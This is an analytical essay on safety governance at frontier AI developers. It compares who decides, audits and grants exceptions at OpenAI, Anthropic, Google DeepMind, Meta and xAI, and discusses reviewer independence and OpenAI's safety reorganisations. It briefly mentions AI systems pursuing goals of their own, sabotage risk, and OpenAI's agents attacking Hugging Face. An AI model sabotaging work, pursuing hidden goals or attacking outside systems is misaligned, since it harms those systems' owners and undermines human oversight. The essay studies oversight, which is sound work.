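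### What five developers disclose

The table shows who does each job at five developers. The OpenAI column draws on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet legal duties. It also draws on rules from the company's older Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Anthropic column combines the company's 2025 and 2026 policies. The other three columns rely on Stelling and colleagues' reading of the companies' 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since. "Undisclosed" means the framework, as these sources describe it, identifies no person or body for the job.

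| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the capability thresholds | Author undisclosed; safety, security, legal and executive leaders may propose changes | Author undisclosed; the board approves the policy | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Runs the evaluations | Team undisclosed; results go to the Safety Advisory Group | Team undisclosed; results go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
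| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No standing committee; the company seeks internal and outside feedback (2025 policy) | Undisclosed | Leaders from several disciplines | Undisclosed |
| Decides | Company leadership; the board may reverse it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Undisclosed | A leadership team | Undisclosed |
| Grants exceptions | No waiver procedure in the 2026 framework; leadership may decide without the advisory group | No named waiver office; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve some risk reports | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
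| Audits | Outsiders test security and safeguards; no commitment to internal audit | An outside reviewer checks procedure about once a year | Governance review by an unnamed body | No commitment to internal audit | The company reviews its own adherence |
| Amends the framework | The legal department runs the process; two boards see material changes | The board, after consulting the Trust (2025 policy) | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

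The row on exceptions is the weakest because OpenAI's 2026 framework has no equivalent of NASA's request for relief. OpenAI commits to holding back any model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures reduce it, so the framework as written has no need for waivers.

A company without a waiver procedure can still make exceptions by interpreting a requirement generously or rewriting it. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through what it calls a holistic judgement of all the evidence. A lenient judgement would have the same effect as a waiver but leave no record that an exception was made. OpenAI reports that it has so far been cautious, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is the right practice, but a written waiver would let outsiders see when OpenAI departed from it.

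The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closer to allowing exceptions. If a model needed stricter safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime, much as NASA requires.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI has the most developed committee structure of the five. Under the rules that Stelling and colleagues quote, staff compile evaluation results into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses how capable the model is and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, then recommends next steps to the company's leadership.

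Leadership makes the decision and may do so without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. The group is therefore an overseer in the sense of the three lines model. It can challenge a release, but it lacks a technical authority's power over waivers.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, sits above the leadership. It can observe the process, review decisions, and demand reports from leadership. If necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is a real power, and few developers publish anything comparable. It has the weakness Schuett describes, since the directors depend largely on the executives for the information they need to decide when to use it, and the framework gives them no internal auditors.

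In the section of its 2026 framework headed "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", OpenAI allocates responsibility to companies within its group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU code, and its directors oversee risk for EU purposes. This helps regulators, who need to know which company to pursue, but employees can't learn from it who owns the risk of a cyberattack by a model. They have to turn to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for further detail on how the company governs deployment.

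The arrangement also creates two boards with oversight duties, one at the Foundation and one in Ireland. OpenAI does not explain what happens if the Irish directors consider a model too risky for Europe and the Foundation's committee disagrees. Such a disagreement may be unlikely, but much of the reason to write down who decides is to prevent confusion in unlikely cases.

### Who can change the rule

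An office can keep its requirement strict only if nobody else can rewrite it. At OpenAI, seven offices or groups may propose changes to the 2026 framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but does not state that either must approve them. It publishes these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

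Putting lawyers in charge makes sense for a document whose main purpose is to satisfy the law. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether a threshold meets a legal standard, but it takes engineering expertise to judge whether the threshold would catch a dangerous model in time.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer changing its own rule. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of model ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that promise.

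In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do. The old policy required Anthropic to protect model weights against theft by governments once its models reached a higher level of ability. That protection is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic will adopt stronger measures of this kind if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

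Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its other reason is that the people applying the policy had a conflict of interest, which the company acknowledged. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it.

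Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

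Anthropic could defend removing the threshold because it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues, and because a threshold that nobody can measure is a poor trigger for action. But who decides matters most when measurement becomes a matter of judgement just as a model approaches the limit. An authority with no stake in the release might also have removed the threshold, but its decision would have been easier to trust.

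Critics complained that Anthropic had let people think its pledge was binding. The old policy had an escape clause, which in the first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still think the promise had value, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return.

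Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses overall risk and explains the reasons for going ahead, including for some models it uses only internally. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would break. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress, and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

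The new policy does take one decision away from management. If Anthropic proceeds partly because its model adds little to the danger that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust is a separate body that can elect and remove some of the company's directors. This approval resembles a waiver, and it applies to the argument most open to abuse, since a company under pressure can nearly always point to a competitor. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewer, which answers part of Williams and Freund's complaint. According to Anthropic's summary, it did not give the Trust a veto over changes to the policy.

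Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in less than five months. Frequent revision is reasonable while the science is changing, and Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes and the reasons for them. Google DeepMind and xAI were less open when they revised their frameworks in 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers access to its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and changed this to a substantial acceleration. Neither company clearly explained why. They may have had good reasons, but unless a company publishes its reasoning, readers cannot tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

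### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025 and later revised their text. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A framework scores zero on any criterion it omits, and a firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of risk governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

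The median score for risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges and who audits, was 20 per cent. Anthropic's 2025 policy scored highest, at 49, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 38 and OpenAI at 35. The report discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Three of the leading developers scored below the median: xAI at 16, Meta at 15 and Google DeepMind at 12. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance point would score 75. The equivalent score was lower in other parts of the assessment, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low partly because AI companies have not adopted practices that other industries already have.

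Scores on the individual criteria are more informative than the totals. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its advisory committee but only 50 per cent for the committee's ability to challenge management, because leadership may decide without it. It scored 90 per cent for its board committee and zero for internal audit. Six other developers, including Meta, also scored zero for internal audit. No company described a central unit that coordinates all its risk work.

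Anthropic scored 75 for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, the only dedicated post of this kind that the researchers found. They could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or oversees them. Under the 2025 policy, the officer both approved decisions to train or deploy models and oversaw the policy's implementation. An officer with both jobs may review their own approvals, as the official at the Johnson Space Center did before the Columbia accident. Anthropic partly guards against this by letting staff report violations anonymously and by promising that reports about the officer can go to the board.

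These grades are for documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Another company may run careful reviews that it never writes about. A framework also gets credit for having a procedure even if it is a bad one, so a promise of outside audits would count even if the auditors knew nothing about AI.

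The ranking of the companies depends on the evidence used. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind overall, at 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch, a separate rating with broader criteria, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Several criteria in the standard also reward the posts and committees of conventional corporate risk management, such as a risk officer and internal audit, although the three lines model built from them has never been well tested. A low governance score is therefore fairly reliable evidence of what a developer has not promised, but weaker evidence of how dangerous its models are.

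### What laws and the White House accord add

Regulators have started to ask for some of the missing structure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that divides risk work into four responsibilities. Each has a natural home in the company:

- **Oversight** means supervising the whole process of assessing and reducing risk. It belongs with a board committee or another suitable independent body.
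- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It belongs with the executives who run research or product development and with the managers under them.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking on them. It belongs with an executive such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** means telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate. It belongs with somebody like a head of internal audit, helped by outside assessors where appropriate.

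These are the three lines, with the board above them. The chapter's model arrangement also bars the executive in charge of support and monitoring from running research or product development, a condition many developers would find demanding. A developer that follows the arrangement can presume it has met this commitment, while one that divides the work differently has to justify its choice. Even the full arrangement does not create a technical authority, because the monitoring executive need not own the requirements or control exceptions to them.

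Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Meta declined to sign and must still meet those duties by other means. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the document that the code requires. The full document may name the owners and auditors that the summary leaves out, in which case European officials would know more than the public.

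California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework, and describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. They must also give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law does not require an internal audit function or an independent audit of the framework. It works mainly by making a company's own promises enforceable. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although the law is unclear about what counts as one.

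This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A statement such as "We may consider outside testing" is almost impossible to violate. OpenAI and Anthropic have written documents covering their legal duties that are separate from the voluntary frameworks describing their own approach. This separation lets a company promise more in the voluntary document than the law demands. It may also mean that the company can't be fined for breaking the more ambitious promises. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to the voluntary one for details of how the company governs deployment, so a court might have to decide whether those details count as part of the legal document.

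New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, including its reliance on published frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act is binding, so a developer operating in both states will answer to two enforcers for much the same document.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump, goes further on structure. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI already has a board committee, so the external auditor would be the larger change there, provided the audit covered the company's adherence to its own framework as well as its security. Google, Meta and xAI would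 have more to build, judging by their 2025 frameworks. The accord has no legal force, so no court could enforce it if a signatory's auditor never saw an evaluation or its committee never met.

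## Independence, and the argument for placing safety inside research

Independence is the degree to which a judge of safety is free of the judged team's interests, management and assumptions. A judge can be free of one of these while depending heavily on another. For example, a developer's managers cannot promote or dismiss an external auditor's staff, but the developer may still pay the auditor's fee, choose which documents the auditor sees and decide whether to renew the contract.

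In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also has a senior role in research, and argued that this would give safety staff more influence. Whether this was a good trade depends on which kinds of independence the staff had before the change, and which of those they lost.

### The parts of independence

Koopman's *Independence and Safety* describes an assessor of self-driving taxis who works for the head of engineering. The head of engineering gets a huge bonus if the release goes ahead on time, and threatens to fire the assessor and ruin their reputation if they refuse to sign. Few people in that position would reject a vehicle that was almost safe enough. Koopman therefore counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular result, apart from their duty to use sound professional judgement.

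If the assessor moved to another department, the head of engineering could no longer dismiss them. That would change the reporting line, which is the part of independence visible on an organisation chart. Independence also depends on budget, because an assessor with no money for tests can only comment on other people's tests, even with a supportive boss.

Pay can also compromise an assessor's independence, even when the reporting line is good. Koopman mentions an assessor with a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if the company fails to deliver on time. That assessor has a financial reason to approve the product, even without being threatened. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). Technology companies routinely pay senior staff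 in equity, but in this role equity gives the person in charge of catastrophic risk a personal stake in the company's valuation.

Reviewers also need to see raw results and question the people who produced them. They need competence across the whole subject, since machine-learning specialists can easily talk past a panel that knows only traditional system safety. They should not have worked on the design, or they will be reviewing their own work. Koopman therefore argues that consultants can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but lose their independence if they do both.

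Engineering standards mostly grade an assessor's independence by organisational separation. IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard behind the rotating-blade example, has three grades: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. An independent person may assess a system at integrity level 1, while level 4 requires an independent organisation. At levels 2 and 3, a novel or complex design is a reason to choose the stricter grade, and frontier models are both novel and complex.

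ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, has four levels of independence for reviewers, I0 to I3. As Koopman summarises them, I0 and I1 involve a reviewer other than the person who produced the work, I2 a reviewer from outside the team, and I3 a reviewer from outside the department. He objects that these levels assume the company will choose a competent reviewer and nobody higher up will interfere. At a start-up whose next funding round depends on an on-time release, the chief executive may want the approval as much as the head of engineering does.

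UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, covers more aspects of independence. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They must not have taken part in the engineering work, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. A safety team could satisfy I3 and still fail UL 4600 because its members helped design the product.

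A reviewer who passes all these tests may still miss a fault that the designer missed, because the two think alike or use the same tools.

### Two reviews that miss the same faults

Suppose a system has 1,000 faults and two reviews each miss 10 per cent of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second review misses 10 of the 100 faults that the first missed, so 10 faults, or 1 per cent, escape both.

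Now suppose that 30 per cent of each review's misses have a shared cause, such as a test that neither team thought to run. Both reviews miss those 30 faults. Each also misses 70 others for its own reasons, and about 5 of these overlap by chance, because 7 per cent of 7 per cent is roughly 0.5 per cent. About 35 faults, or 3.5 per cent, escape both reviews. That is three and a half times as many as before, although each review still misses 100 faults.

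The shared misses also limit what extra effort can achieve. If both reviews halved their separate misses, from 70 to 35, about 31 faults would still escape. A third review with the same blind spot would miss the same 30. Halving the shared misses instead would leave about 20. With numbers like these, a developer should spend money on making the checks different before making them more thorough.

The 30 per cent is an assumption, and an organisation chart gives no way to estimate it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring it. The paper is about software security, where AI models increasingly write, defend and test code. Ghanem treats independence as a property of each pair of builder and checker, because the same checker may be independent of one builder and closely correlated with another.

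Let *b* be the chance that the builder introduces a certain kind of flaw in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it there. Averaging over the situations the system will meet gives the share of cases in which a flaw escapes:

*P*(escape) = average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*)

The covariance is positive when the builder and checker tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose half the situations are easy, and builder and checker each fail in 2 per cent of them, while each fails in 18 per cent of the hard ones. Each fails 10 per cent of the time on average, so the escape rate would be 1 per cent if their failures were independent. The real rate is the average of 0.04 per cent in the easy half and 3.24 per cent in the hard half, or 1.64 per cent. The rate is higher only because some situations are hard for both, even though builder and checker never communicate.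 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same effect among people, when 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Ghanem's ratio divides the actual escape rate by the rate independence predicts. In practice, it compares how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the builder and checker fail together. The easy and hard situations give a ratio of 1.64, and the two reviews with a shared cause would give about 3.5.

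AI gives builders and checkers a new way to miss the same problems. Under the cyber requirement, for example, the safeguard team might use a language model to invent attacks and train its filter on them, while evaluators in another department use the same model to write their test attacks. Any kind of attack the model never produces will be missing from both the training data and the test. The same thing happens if the safeguard team tunes its filter on the evaluators' test set, because a good score then shows only that the filter handles attacks it has already seen.

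The strictest form of independence in IEEE 1012, a software verification standard, is technical, managerial and financial. Ghanem points out that two groups could meet the standard while using the same model and sharing its blind spots. Buying a model from another vendor only partly helps, because vendors train on overlapping public data.

The evidence so far comes mainly from studies of generated programs. In one preprint that Ghanem cites, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents write 48 versions of a program, and the versions often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote of three versions still cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another preprint, Nogueira and colleagues combined the answers of five models and got less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have given. Goel and colleagues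 found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which weakens the case for checking the best models with other top models.

None of these studies measured a developer's safety evaluations, and Ghanem presents his claim about models that build, defend and test together as a hypothesis. Measuring the ratio for an AI company would be hard. An outside group could plant known weaknesses in a copy of the cyber filter and count how many the evaluators miss. But the company would also need a set of known flaws that its own builders had introduced, and it has found only some of those. There may be too few serious flaws to calculate a reliable ratio.

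A developer can reduce the overlap without measuring it exactly. Ghanem prefers checks that involve no learned model where they exist, such as a program that tests code for memory errors. But these checks cover only the properties that somebody wrote down, so a person who owns the requirement still has to judge whether those are the right ones. People can also lose their independence if they read a model's verdict before forming their own view. Evaluators should record their judgement before they see the model's, which takes almost no extra effort.

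### The case for separation and the replies to it

People who want a separate safety unit argue that production pressure biases judgement, that a separate management line resists this pressure, and that the unit will still have enough knowledge and power to be effective. All three claims must be true for the argument to work, because a unit that resists pressure but cannot understand the engineering is of little use.

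The claim about pressure has the best support. NASA's managers reclassified the foam strike before Columbia's last flight when they wanted to launch, and Koopman assumes that outcomes will eventually follow incentives whatever people intend. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety "culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike was in a good position to see which projects the company put first, though a departing employee may be bitter or know only part of the story.

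Supporters of integration can accept all this and still object that a separate unit is still under production pressure, because its members have the same chief executive as the product teams and often the same equity. Koopman offers a partial remedy that would also suit an integrated team. If the company cannot release a product without a favourable assessment, managers who want to meet the release date have a reason to help the assessment succeed. This works only if someone other than those managers decides what counts as favourable. Production pressure is therefore a strong reason to separate that decision from the product teams, but a weaker reason to move every safety researcher into a different department.

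An independent safety unit can also resist pressure too late to affect how a model is trained. If the unit first sees the model when it is finished, it can approve, delay or refuse it, but cannot change the data that went into it. A safety researcher who works with the training team can ask for a different training method months earlier, when the change is easier to make and nobody has announced a launch. This is probably the best argument for integration, and it is stronger in an AI company than in a shipyard because training determines so much of how a model behaves.

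However, researchers lose some independence when they influence a system early, since anyone who helped choose a safeguard has helped shape the design and is a poor choice to certify it. Early influence also doesn't settle what happens when the training team ignores the advice. Koopman asks whether an unfavourable assessment is a veto, a list of problems to fix before release, or a guideline that managers regularly ignore. An adviser inside the team may have a lot of informal influence, but that influence depends on the goodwill of the people they advise.

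The case for separation is weakest in assuming that the safety unit will keep its knowledge and power. NASA's safety staff had a separate office but lost arguments to engineers who knew more. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) likewise argues that a central AI safety team can become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on", while the people closest to the models write none of the assessments. Many security organisations have moved analysts into engineering teams for this reason.

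Staff rotation, full access to models and sole control of waivers would help a separate safety unit keep its knowledge and power, but they take a lot of resources. Placing safety staff inside research teams takes fewer resources and makes it more likely that somebody reads a warning. But it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the warning, and an engineer can ignore a teammate almost as easily as a report from a separate unit.

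Supporters of integration and supporters of separation are therefore often talking about different jobs. Integration is most useful for meeting a safety requirement, and separation for deciding whether the requirement has been met or should be waived. A company could do both by placing safety researchers throughout its research teams and leaving those decisions to a small separate office. In practice, the two approaches conflict because few people understand frontier models well enough to do either job, and a company may not have enough of them to staff both groups.

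### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI has often reorganised its safety work, so it should provide good evidence on this question. When its head of trust and safety stepped down in 2023, the company set up three teams instead of finding a successor, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on the safe deployment of models, Superalignment on controlling future systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the dangers of the most advanced models.

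OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders, a public mission and a promise of a fifth of the company's computing power. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that it received about 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. If the figures are right, the team's separate identity did little to help it because others controlled computing power, the resource it needed most.

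OpenAI disbanded two more teams over the next two years. The AGI Readiness team, named after artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with broadly human-level ability), ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company closed the Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. OpenAI had created that team to promote the company's mission, and with that job and seven people it was probably never much of a check on releases, though critics often list it among the lost safety teams.

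Preparedness lasted longer, but its leader kept changing. Aleksander Madry led it until mid-2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and had stepped down by April 2025. OpenAI then hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead it in February 2026. That makes three heads in under three years, whereas the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight. None of the three has had much time to build the staff and the reputation for saying no that an independent judge needs.

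The team's work had also begun to spread out well before 2026. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, such as evaluations and safeguards, while the company had put all governance under its Safety Advisory Group. This is close to the sensible compromise of keeping the technical work near the models and the judgement in one place, except that the advisory group can only make recommendations under its published rules. A former employee told Obsolete that safety details were so siloed that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

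### Mark Chen's reasons for the move

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under one executive. Zeff, who obtained a memo about the merger, reported in Wired that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment and a vice-president of research, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. His interim replacement, Saachi Jain, reports to Glaese. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, adds that Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who wrote the memo.

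Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, and that the company therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

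The point about coordination is reasonable. A two-week handover between research and safety is a nuisance for a company that releases one model a year, but it takes up half the time available if the company releases one every month. Evaluators may then still be testing a version the researchers have already replaced.

But short release cycles also create production pressure, which is the main reason for keeping safety separate. In the memo, Chen treats the faster pace as a fact that the safety teams must adapt to. A separate safety office could have replied that the pace was the hazard and that OpenAI should slow down until its checks caught up. A safety head whose superiors also want to advance the research can still say this, but has less to gain from it.

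Glaese's background counts in favour of the move. As head of alignment, she presumably understands the models far better than NASA's outside safety staff understood the Shuttle's heat shield. But she must now weigh research goals against safety goals herself. If two executives held these jobs, they would have to take a disagreement about a release to somebody above them, which would usually leave a record. Glaese can settle the matter privately, and nobody else may learn that there was a conflict.

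If safety work at OpenAI gets better or worse after the July change, it will be hard to say how much the new reporting line contributed, because safety had not been fully separate from research before and the company was also losing experienced people for other reasons. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures that summer of the head of ethics, a former leader of safety teams, and several senior business executives, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

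### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial on 18 August.

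In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web also reports that Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI but now works on the implications of self-improving AI systems, and OpenAI's statement did not contradict this. So the dispute is mostly over whether people spread across other teams still make up a team. The company had described a similar arrangement more than a year earlier.

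Whom the risk leaders answer to day to day matters more. If each leader takes instructions from Jain, and she compares their results and can object to a release, OpenAI still has a central safety function, regardless of its name. If they take most of their instructions from the managers of the teams they sit in, Jain receives reports but has little control. The Next Web described the leaders as working inside the teams that ship the product, which suggests the second arrangement, while OpenAI's statement suggests the first. OpenAI had not named the leaders, so outsiders could not check which was right.

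Since then, having safety staff under a research executive has apparently not stopped OpenAI from making an expensive and cautious decision. In early August it slowed work on Astra because of the model's cyber abilities. In September it rated Astra as critical for cyber capability, the first model to which it had given that rating. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections.

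This is weak evidence for integration. OpenAI made the decision weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when politicians and journalists were watching closely, and it has not said who made it. A fairer test would be how OpenAI handles a dangerous model when there is little outside scrutiny and a competitor is about to launch. The attack is equally weak evidence against integration, because it happened in the same month as Chen's memo, when the new structure had hardly had time to affect anything.

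### Changes since October 2026

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then published a letter to its board and safety committees, asking OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

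Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the evidence is private, and a company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But OpenAI investigates its own safety researchers and decides whether they keep their jobs, so even a fair dismissal can make the others more cautious about speaking up. OpenAI could reduce this problem by requiring a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone whose job is to judge a model's safety.

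David Robinson, who resigned the same month, thinks the problem goes deeper than how the company is organised. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that, in an essay for the Atlantic, he blamed a culture of extreme confidence, in which people expect to fix problems as they arise, and called for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. If Robinson is right, moving the safety teams back out of research would change less than its supporters hope. But nuclear power and aviation, the fields he admires, rely heavily on outside authorities that can refuse permission, so adopting their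 expertise would probably also mean adopting some separation.

Madry returned to OpenAI in October after leaving in May. Infobae reports that he will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy. The role offers the early influence that placing safety inside research is meant to provide, at a higher level than most safety staff reach. The announcement says he will advise on strategy but does not mention a veto over releases.

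OpenAI's outside assessors, who signed their agreements in November, answer to their own organisations, so no OpenAI manager controls their careers. Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months and publish two reports. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

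Access to information is the weak point. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Access to employees matters because they are often the people who know which tests were not run. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

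### What a reporting line settles

The table shows how reporting to someone outside research and product affects each part of a unit's independence, and compares this with what is known about OpenAI.

| Part of independence | Effect of a separate reporting line | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Protects reviewers from the judged team's managers, up to the first boss they share | Safety teams report to the vice-president of research and safety |
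| Budget | None unless the unit also controls its own money and computing power | Superalignment reportedly got a small fraction of the computing power promised |
| Pay and promotion | Takes performance reviews away from the judged team, but leaves equity in place | The 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness offered equity |
| Information | None, and distance may make it worse | Outside assessors see code and unreleased models but have limited contact with staff |
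| Competence | None, and skills may go out of date | Placing safety in research probably helps |
| No hand in the design | Makes it easier to keep reviewers out of the design | Chen wants safety staff to shape models early |
| Different assumptions | None if both teams use the same models and test sets | Depends on the tools each team uses |

A separate reporting line stops someone who wants a release from punishing the person who objects to it, but only below the first boss they share. If safety and research share a vice-president, that vice-president can settle their disputes before the chief executive hears of them. If they share only the chief executive, the dispute at least reaches someone who answers to the board.

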